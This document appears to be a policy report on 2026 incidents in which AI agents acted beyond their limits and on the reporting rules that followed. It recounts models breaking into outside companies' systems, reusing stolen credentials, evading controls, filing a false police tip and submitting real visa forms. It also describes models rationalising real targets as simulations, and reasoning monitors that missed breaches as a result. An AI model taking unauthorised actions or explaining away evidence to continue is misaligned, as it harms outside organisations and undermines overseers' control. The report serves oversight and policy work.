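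- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

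The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything.

Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after failing to abort its task. The July search had missed this case because it left out records from a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the case in August while collecting records for METR to review. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training, and found nothing else as serious. According to the same assessment, Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so the harm in that case went beyond unauthorised reading.

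Tests by Google and Meta also led to breaches of outside organisations. In Meta's case, a model hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

### Visa forms, a murder tip and Medicare

The cases Anthropic disclosed on October 9 were milder and arose from ordinary office tasks rather than hacking exercises. In one, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead.

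*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies this incident as the case of the 20 visa applications sent to the State Department. That is likely, but Anthropic didn't publicly name the agency that received the form. The department processed none of the applications and found no breach of its systems.

The dates are less certain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who put 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places all 20 in 2026. The two accounts therefore differ by a year on the length of the delay for 19 of the forms.

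In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip claiming to recall someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator read it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, and police found no sign that anyone had entered their systems.

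Anthropic considered the real-world effects of its October cases minimal. That seems right for these two, though partly because of the spam filter in Philadelphia. A plausible tip that reached a detective could have taken up days of work or drawn suspicion onto someone who happened to live nearby.

Agents also acted on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened on June 18 and came to light by September 10, 84 days later. Australia has since reviewed the case.

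### Slow to detect, quicker to tell

A developer can be slow to notice an incident or slow to tell anyone about it, and the table separates these delays where the dates allow. All dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise. Where only a month is known, the delay is a range covering every possible day, and "late September" means September 21 to 30.

| Case | Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure | Days to detect | Days from detection to notice |
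|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 21 (by OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | 85–114 for the earliest | 3 |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | August | By September | September | 182–242 | – |
| Visa applications, batch of 19 | August 2025 or August 2026 | Late September | October 8 | October 9 | 386–425 or 21–60 | 8–17 |
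| Visa application, single | May | Late September | October 8 | October 9 | 113–152 | 8–17 |
| Philadelphia tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | 72 | 9 |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | By September 10 | – | – | Up to 84 | – |

The Philadelphia police heard about the tip after 81 days, and for the first 72 of those Anthropic had not found it. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, which is fair as a complaint about the whole period. But Anthropic knew about the tip for nine days before telling them, which doesn't fit the claim that it hid the tip for more than two months.

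Nine days is still slow for a message that needed only a phone call, and the State Department may have waited longer. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, and the company contacted the State Department on October 8.

The eight days that make Hugging Face's row look best count from the start of the break-in. OpenAI took about 55 days from the first signs in May to recognise what its agents were doing and tell Hugging Face. It investigated an alarm on June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, but let the test continue, so neither better detection nor a faster notice would have fixed the mistake. Someone needed the authority, and a clear instruction, to stop the test.

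A reporting deadline could shorten the nine days in Philadelphia but not the 72. To shorten the 72 days, developers would have to keep records of what their agents do and search them regularly. If Anthropic had searched every week, found the tip on the first search and told the police within three days, the police would have known about it within ten days.

Searching is difficult. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was a simulation. Network logs are a useful check because they record which addresses an agent contacted, regardless of what it wrote about them. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, has published a letter asking Anthropic whether anyone collected and reviewed such logs, and whether anyone saw unusual traffic before July 23.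 According to the letter, lawmakers had already asked the second question in August, and the company did not answer.

A strict reporting deadline without a duty to search could discourage developers from looking for incidents. A developer that searches hard will find more incidents, and so face more deadlines and bad publicity, than one that never looks. Regulators could offset this by treating a developer more leniently when it finds and reports an incident itself than when a victim or journalist finds it first.

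### Did any law require a report?

No law clearly required a report in any of these cases, although the Hugging Face breach came close. Of the laws on AI incidents, only California's and the EU's were in force.

Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, so the only California reporting rule that could apply was the one on models that deceive their developers. OpenAI's agents evaded its controls, and the exclusion for tests that provoke deception might not apply, because ExploitGym measured hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI would have had to report only if it concluded that its agents had deceived it and made a catastrophe more likely. If it had concluded that on July 20, its report would have been due by August 4. An announcement on its website would not have met the requirement.

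The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. Ordinary readers would call the Hugging Face breach serious. Counting from July 20, the deadline would have been July 25. OpenAI could argue that an unreleased research model caused most of the damage and that the EU's law covers models on the European market, but that argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol.

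The same rule might cover Anthropic's first three breaches, with a deadline of July 29 for incidents found on July 24. It is debatable whether they were serious enough, because Anthropic reported no lasting disruption but Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records. California's law is less likely to apply because Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. If the fourth breach met the definition, it carried more legal risk because Anthropic found it in August, the month the Commission's enforcement powers began.

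Neither law required a report about the visa forms or the murder tip, neither of which hurt anyone. The Medicare case would also have had to meet California's definition, and the state's law creates no general duty to warn a foreign government. In all of these cases, the developer had to decide for itself whom to tell. After the October disclosures, the White House demanded immediate notice in future.

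A simpler reporting trigger would have covered the serious cases, including the Hugging Face incident and all four of Anthropic's breaches. If an agent gets into someone else's computer system without permission, the developer should report it, whether or not anyone can prove damage. This trigger would leave out most of the stray forms, which developers could summarise every few months.

The trigger has to be fairly narrow because automated searches flag so many records that a regulator would learn less from seeing them all than from a few good reports. The first stage of Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million records, about 2 per cent of the total, and the second stage found no new case as serious as the four the company already knew about.

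### A test with the internet switched on

Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The institute reported on August 4 that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. It counted 19 unauthorised actions across ten of 122 runs.

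Such actions occurred in about 8 per cent of runs, with an average of nearly two in each of those runs. With only 122 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 14 per cent. These figures come from a hacking test without safeguards, so they can't be used to predict how often a bank's customer-service agent would do something similar.

They do help explain why developers miss this behaviour before release. If it occurs in 8 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries the same thing five times has about a 65 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to around 1 per cent. A report that a model passed such a test is of little use unless it gives the number of attempts.

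The institute is a government body, so the government was the operator in this case, and laws that require developers to notify governments added nothing. An official tester that gives an agent a live connection needs the same stop rules and records as a company does.

### Bad tests or a new kind of failure

Many people attribute these cases more to careless companies than to AI. The Next Web blames weak control over the outside firms that build tests, and points out that developers had deliberately removed the models' safeguards. Techlore, a privacy and security publication, suspects that companies that make basic security mistakes find it easier to blame a powerful model.

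Ordinary mistakes in security and supervision contributed to these incidents. One firm built all four of the tests in which Anthropic's models attacked outsiders, and a similar mistake left each one connected to the internet. Anthropic thinks the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Two of Anthropic's first three victims had simple weaknesses that any attacker might have used. OpenAI had let many agents share the same credentials. Anthropic's October cases partly reflect loose instructions, as when a model submitted forms because nobody had told it not to.

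But bad configuration explains how the agents reached outside systems better than it explains what they did there. OpenAI's agents defeated controls using flaws that the software's maker didn't know about, and they shared their discoveries so that others could use them. OpenAI accepts that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and calls the episode the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

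On July 30, Anthropic considered its own cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developer intends. It based this view partly on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later changed its assessment and identified two problems in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

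Researchers found evidence for this by replaying the incidents. They restarted Mythos 5 partway through its record and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier history.

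In most of the replays, Anthropic's research model kept attacking. Anthropic had been pleased that, in the July account, the model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but this may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, going ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the faulty test and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The set-up was the same for all of them, so the difference must come from the models. A simulation can't show exactly how they would behave on the real internet, especially since the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Still, the results suggest that the models were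 at fault as well as the test environment.

"A new kind of failure" overstates what happened in Anthropic's cases. Each involved models working alone on the task they had been given, and Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before. The coordination among OpenAI's agents is more plausibly new, but those agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had a larger aim.

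The two readings require different warnings. If a test supplier has left a connection open, every developer that uses it needs to know the same day. If a model tends to explain away evidence that its target is real, its operators need to know, even if their systems are configured correctly. A useful report would therefore describe the conditions and the agent's behaviour: whether the agent had internet access, which safeguards were off, what its instructions allowed, which model and version it used, and what it did when it found signs that a system was real.

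It should also separate the facts from the explanation. Anthropic had the main facts of three breaches within days but needed weeks to work out why the models behaved that way, and its first explanation, in July, was too favourable to the models. A regulator that waited for a settled cause would have learned of the breaches far too late, and one that took the July explanation as final would have told developers only to check their network settings. Companies could report the dates, the model and the damage immediately and add the cause later, without penalty for revising an honest first guess. A safe harbour would matter most for the second report, which would describe what engineers knew and when.

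## October to December 2026: a US incident-reporting system takes shape

When developers disclosed the break-ins of summer 2026, the United States had no federal law on reporting AI incidents, though Congress had a bill to create one. That autumn the White House introduced a voluntary accord and a task force, and three agencies published guidance. Developers could still largely decide what to tell the government and when, except where narrow state laws applied.

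### The bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Under the bill, a developer that discovered a dangerous capability, a security breach or a safety incident would have seven days to report it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department would have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

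Under this bill, a capability would be reportable even if nobody had misused it. If a test showed that a new model could find thousands of serious software weaknesses, as Anthropic said of Claude Mythos Preview, the government could learn of it within a week. Under the state laws, officials normally receive only quarterly summaries of some risk assessments.

How much the bill would reveal depends on the Commerce Department, which would choose the models it covers and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. Moran's office says this would keep the rules technically realistic and avoid needless burdens. Technical thresholds go out of date quickly, so they are better set by an agency than written into a statute. But members of Congress would vote without knowing whether a "dangerous" capability means helping a beginner write attack code or outperforming an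 expert.

The seven-day deadline would have made little difference in the Philadelphia case. A report on the false murder tip would have been due on October 5, only two days before Anthropic told the police.

Neither Moran's bill nor the FRONTIER Act, a second bill from July, was in force when Anthropic made its October disclosures. Congress would also have to decide whether a federal statute pre-empts, or displaces, the state laws. One national rule would save developers from filing the same report in several states. But if the Commerce Department set high thresholds, pre-emption could leave some incidents unreported that New York would otherwise hear about within 72 hours. The states' existing approach avoids that problem because they can accept compliance with a federal rule only if it is about as strict as their own.

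### A pledge and a warning

On September 29, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page text commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

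Trump called these promises "morally binding". They carry no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted at the time that nothing the White House had released gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

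After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false tip on October 9, the task force told developers they must report incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They didn't specify a punishment, and the government had not yet designed a reporting process.

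At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force put Michael in charge of building a system through which developers would warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. It also adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, ending on February 12, 2027.

It is unclear whether reporting will become compulsory. Attendees at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI. But MeriTalk reports that on October 17 Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

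The government could require some reports without a new law from Congress. It could add the requirement to contracts with developers that sell to federal agencies, or use the Defense Production Act, as President Biden did in 2023. Contracts would not cover developers with no government business, and Biden used the Act to ask for quarterly information about defence-related capabilities, not immediate incident reports. The next president could also drop either requirement more easily than one set by statute.

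### What the agencies call a control incident

The guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA came out the day after the task force met, under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices range from preparing for an incident to telling the public about one. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may also use them.

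An agent's uninstructed actions count as a control incident only if they are "significant" and break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Anthropic's instructions in the Philadelphia case never mentioned submitting forms, but a company can reasonably argue that any office task implicitly forbids sending the police invented evidence. It would be harder to decide whether a tip that ended up in a spam filter was significant.

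As Hoefer points out, the definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the developer, so it covers far more than the state laws do. It also extends beyond hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical equipment without authority, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments.

In a control near miss, such an incident was foreseeable or imminent but didn't happen. A hypothetical example shows how these categories probably differ. A company lets an agent pay invoices of up to $10,000 but requires a person to approve anything larger.

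| What happens | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The agent splits a $30,000 invoice into four payments to avoid asking for approval | Control incident |
| It tries to split the invoice, but the bank's software blocks the payments | Control near miss |
| A hidden command in an email tells it to pay a criminal, and it does | Cyberattack |
| An employee mistakenly tells it to pay the wrong supplier | Human error |
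| It misreads a $90 invoice and pays $900 | Ordinary malfunction |

The agencies exclude the hidden-command case because an attacker directed the payment. In a cybersecurity incident, someone compromises a computer system or its information, while in a control incident the AI system itself causes the problem. The remedies also differ. After the malicious email, the company needs to screen what the agent reads, and the police can look for the sender. When the agent splits an invoice on its own, the developer may need to change how it trains the model.

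Mixing the two could also mislead people who study the reports. If criminals sent twice as many malicious emails next year, a combined count might rise sharply even though the models were no more likely to break their limits on their own.

The distinction is less helpful on the first day. A company that sees four odd payments may need a week to find out whether an email prompted them, and it shouldn't wait that long to call the bank or the developer. A first report should therefore allow the answer "cause unknown". Michael's planned system could take such reports more easily than one limited to control incidents, because it is also meant to cover hacks and jailbreaks.

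The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar also objects that the guidance neglects victims. None of the organisations affected by the agents in 2026 was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience. He also notes that the guidance's list of things to monitor leaves out the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. An outside company often has records of these when the developer doesn't.

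The complaint about victims is only partly fair. The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations it only passed through to reach its target. They also ask developers to share timelines and transcripts with the people cleaning up the damage. But this helps victims only after the developer has noticed the incident, and at least two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing when the company contacted them. Operators therefore need their own alarms to detect incidents before a developer contacts them.

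### What a developer should keep

The agencies want a developer to be able to reconstruct each step its agent took. According to National Law Review, they ask for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs, the agent's written reasoning, and records of tool use and network traffic. If they are needed for an investigation, the developer should also keep the model's weights and its checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

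Investigators with access to a model's weights can rerun an incident. Anthropic changed its explanation of its models' attacks partly because it could restart a model midway through the record and change the model's input. Checkpoints saved during training may also show when a behaviour first appeared, which a log of the final model can't.

The agencies also ask developers to keep records of actions that their controls blocked. If a control blocks 95 per cent of an agent's attempts to leave its test environment, an average of 19 attempts will fail for every one that succeeds. A developer with two escapes a year can't tell from those alone whether a change in training has helped, but it would also have about 38 blocked attempts to study. Hoefer makes a similar case for near misses, which can reveal a weakness that repeatedly almost causes an accident.

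Such records are useful only if the agent can't alter them, so the agencies tell developers to keep agents away from the monitoring software and to treat anything a model writes as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. People should verify the key facts, with a cross-check by models from a different family, because a second copy of the same model might explain away the same evidence. Developers can also set out decoys, known as canaries, that raise an alarm if an escaped agent touches them.

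Before restarting an agent, the developer should rebuild its systems from verified copies, check that the alarms and shutdown controls work, and confirm, for example by replaying the incident, that the new controls would have caught it. But a replay mostly tests the route the agent took last time. OpenAI's agents found a new way out a day after the company resumed testing in July 2026. The agencies' advice to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes is therefore as important as the replay.

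Incidents during training need particular care. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions breaking a rule, the model may learn to break the rule without mentioning it. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", which avoids reinforcing the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect.

All this evidence is expensive to store and may contain other people's data. If an agent copies rows from someone else's database, the incident log may contain them too. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the guidance with their privacy duties and document-deletion schedules before an incident happens. Waiting is risky because logs that expire after 30 days may already be gone when an investigation needs them.

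Developers should first file any reports the law requires, including cyber incident reports to CISA. The agencies then invite them to share control incidents and near misses with the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. A voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, which is more useful to other developers than a list of compromised computers.

MeriTalk reports that NIST will examine what AI incident reports need to contain and how its guidance on keeping logs should change. NIST also plans a permanent community of organisations to share lessons, after more than 400 people took part in its workshop. Participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, so a company also needs controls that can stop an agent without waiting for staff to act.

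### The price of candour

Records that would help prevent future incidents can also be used in lawsuits. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same facts. He cites work by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommending that reporting systems cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports.

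Companies may need encouragement to report incidents because staying silent can cost them less. Suppose an incident would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and fines if it became public. Reporting it would therefore cost $10 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone else exposes the incident, and the company then pays the $10 million plus a penalty for concealment. The expected cost of silence is 0.2 × ($10 million + the penalty). The penalty would have to be more than $40 million for silence to cost more than reporting, but California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

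The next table changes two of these invented figures. A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting to $3 million, and better detection raises the chance of exposure to 50 per cent.

| Chance of exposure if the company stays silent | Cost if it reports | Penalty at which silence costs more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 million | Above $40 million |
| 20% | $3 million | Above $5 million |
| 50% | $10 million | Above $10 million |
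| 50% | $3 million | No penalty needed |

Other factors also affect what real companies decide. Some employees would refuse to hide an incident, and customers may forgive a breach more readily than a lie. The calculation still suggests that a modest penalty can work if outsiders are likely to find the incident and reporting it does the company limited legal damage. Victims' logs, independent researchers, auditors and whistleblowers all raise the chance of exposure. CNA reports that AI companies disclosed some of the 2026 breakouts only after independent researchers found them.

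Heavier liability can make companies less willing to report incidents. On September 30 a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more reason to fight attacks by rogue agents (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). It probably would, since a company that expects to pay for an accident spends more on preventing it. But if the legal cost in the first row rose from $10 million to $20 million, the penalty needed to discourage silence would double to $80 million.

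Who receives the reports also matters. Ferguson helps lead the task force that demands them, and within days of the accord his FTC was laying the groundwork for legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian account of Bloomberg's reporting. Clayton has also told developers that they are responsible if their products hack a website. Those positions are defensible, but a developer's lawyer would consider them before letting an engineer write a frank report. NIST would be a less threatening recipient because it doesn't prosecute companies, but only if it could promise not to pass the reports to agencies that do.

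Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in late October, weeks after disclosing its agents' visa applications. A company about to sell shares has a reason to avoid publicising bad news, although hiding a serious problem from investors carries legal risks.

The October guidance doesn't address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications between lawyers and clients out of court. National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, to preserve that protection. This may be good advice for a defendant, but it could keep the most informative account of an incident in a law firm's files, where others can't see it.

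Although the guidance is voluntary, National Law Review also expects courts to use it as a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. A developer might then be criticised for not writing an after-action report, or face trouble over the report's contents if it did write one.

A narrow safe harbour would deal with much of this. It would stop agencies and plaintiffs from using the report itself against the company, but they could still use logs, witnesses and other evidence they obtained independently. CIRCIA protects companies' reports to CISA in roughly this way. The victim of an attack could still seek compensation, so the company would save less than it does in the table, but engineers could describe a mistake without their account being used against their employer. A company that lied or reported late should lose the protection.

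### Twelve months of relief

On November 12 the task force discussed a different kind of protection, which would limit legal action over the incident as well as use of the report. Journalists disagree about who would get it.

According to Shorouk News' account of the Bloomberg story, officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. The source was an unnamed administration official. CNA, citing an administration statement, describes options to let critical infrastructure providers disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force asked regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

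After the Hugging Face breach, relief for attacked companies might have protected Hugging Face from a regulator who thought its security was poor, while relief for AI companies that report incidents might have protected OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack.

The evidence favours the first reading. Geller quotes the task force on organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which fits victims much better than developers of runaway agents. Even the reason Bloomberg's official gave, that the standards agencies use when responding to cyber incidents may be out of date, fits victims. But the accounts still conflict, and the proposal could cover both groups if it applies to any company that reports a cyber incident, because hackers also target developers.

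It is reasonable to give victims of attacks relief from penalties. A power company that expects a fine may delay reporting an attack to the government, which leaves other power companies less time to prepare. It is also harsh to punish a company for failing to stop an attack that almost nobody could have stopped a year earlier.

But European supervisors have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same change in the threat. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until October 31 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, according to PYMNTS. British authorities also expect firms to be ready to fix weaknesses faster. If American regulators excused every company breached with the help of AI, they would treat a bank that left a known weakness open for 50 days the same as one that fixed it in two days. Relief should depend on reasonable precautions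 and a prompt report.

Its value would also depend on whether the 12 months limit when federal agencies can bring cases or determine which incidents are protected. If agencies only held off for a year, they could open a case in the thirteenth month, so a careful lawyer would still advise companies not to report. A promise covering every incident reported during the year would be more valuable, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits or cases brought by state attorneys general.

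As of November, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was also due to expire in December. The act supports the exchange of information about digital threats and protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. If Congress let it lapse, operators could be less sure that they could legally monitor for attacks, even if reporting an attack gave them more protection from regulators.

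### Auditors by the new year

On December 3 administration officials met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on some dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. The companies will also announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
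- By January 31, 2027, the companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance with the accord.

None of these dates is a deadline for companies to report an incident to the government. The auditors could still improve reporting, because a developer is less likely to overlook an escaped agent if an outsider reads its logs. The auditors would therefore raise the chance of exposure in the earlier calculation.

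The timetable leaves 28 days to hire the auditors, and the minimum standards can come a month after the auditors start. Until the standards exist, auditors can examine logs and ask questions but can't determine whether a company meets them.

The auditors may also lack independence, since each company will choose and presumably pay its own. Listed companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work under public rules, and investors see their opinions. Under the accord, a company's board could be the only one to see a worrying audit. Kupor has suggested that auditors report to boards while officials can still check compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That would help with early warning only if the government saw serious findings when the auditor made them.

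A company could reasonably object to publishing a full audit, because it may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. The company could instead publish the auditor's name, the period and systems examined, the number of control incidents and near misses, and whether it fixed the problems from the previous audit.

At the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography don't pose "an immediate and widespread threat". AI's ability to make such discoveries has consequences for nearly every operator. Banks, for example, rely on cryptography to protect payments, so they need more than a general reassurance to decide which systems, if any, to replace first.

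### Who gains from the rules

By early October, some leaders of AI companies had asked for federal regulation, according to El Cronista. Critics of such requests suspect that large developers want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. The suspicion has a sound economic basis, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If auditors, secure logs and lawyers cost $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on them, while one with $50 million would spend 10 per cent.

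A duty to report still threatens small companies less than a licence requirement would, and lawmakers can exempt them from the expensive parts, as the states partly do with their $500 million revenue threshold. But exempting them from all incident reporting would be a mistake, because a small company's escaped agent can do as much damage as a large company's. A short report after a serious incident costs little, and a small company could file one without having to undergo an annual audit.

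Large developers may gain more by making the rules they face too weak. Under the accord, the signatories will meet regularly to set standards for their own systems. Clayton is also working with them on common industry standards, and Michael is working with AI companies on incident-reporting protocols. A company with a poor record of detecting escaped agents has a strong incentive to argue that most escapes aren't "significant".

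Officials reasonably reply that they can't write sensible thresholds without people who know how the models work. Clayton has pointed to finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve developed risk models jointly with the firms they oversee. But American financial regulators can inspect and punish firms, which gives a bank a reason to negotiate honestly. The task force had shown no comparable power over the accord when it began, and it named no penalty when it warned developers in October.

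A developer's proposal may be sound despite the conflict of interest, but the conflict is a reason to test the proposal on known cases. Before settling on a threshold, officials could publish a draft rule and state which of the 2026 incidents it would have covered, when each report would have been due and who would have received it. Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police and smaller developers could then object before the rule took effect.

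## October to November 2026: British and Australian proposals

Most leading developers are American, so the US government can make demands of them under its own laws, while Britain and Australia depend heavily on foreign companies' models. In autumn 2026 both governments looked for ways to hear about incidents sooner. Australia proposed duties for developers, while the British government worked mainly through a bill on essential services, which places duties on operators and their IT suppliers.

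### Australia's six duties

In July the Australian government announced mandatory national AI Standards and an Office of AI to coordinate their design, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. Copyright and data centres were prominent in that plan. In September, OpenAI told the government that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare statistics portal in June. It sent the message to a generic inbox that officials checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A reporting deadline of a few hours would achieve little if officials checked for reports only once a day.

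On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and three ministers announced that they would use the AI Standards to impose safety duties on every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six. A company would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
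- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly";
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would run the independent evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do this work.

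The security duty would apply during training, which is when OpenAI's agent got into the portal. The evaluation duty would go further than California's law, under which a developer publishes its own account of its tests.

Albanese said officials were already writing the legislation (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, Bloomberg). But the ministers published no draft, start date or scale of penalties. They described frontier AI as the most sophisticated models of the day, which is too vague for a company to determine whether the law covers it. The test could be based on computing power, capability or revenue. The government also hasn't defined a serious risk or a notifiable incident, or decided how many hours "rapidly" allows or whether directors could be personally penalised.

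### The review of the Medicare case

On the same day, the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare incident, which the prime minister's department led. It accepted all of them and said work had begun. It didn't release the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore can't check the recommendations against the evidence.

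The review recommends considering mandatory, time-limited reports on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents that agents cause. The reports on misaligned behaviour could cover an agent that deceives its own developer without touching anyone else's computers. The review also recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Recommendation 4 suggests modelling these on Australia's existing "limited use" protections, a form of safe harbour. The ministers' announcement didn't mention such protections.

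Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence has developed the idea further. In a letter to Albanese on October 12, it recommended expanding the protections for information that frontier companies disclose voluntarily. Its final report, which makes 46 recommendations, would extend these protections to information that companies are required to hand over, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Protections limited to voluntary disclosures would cover few reports once reporting becomes compulsory. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence.

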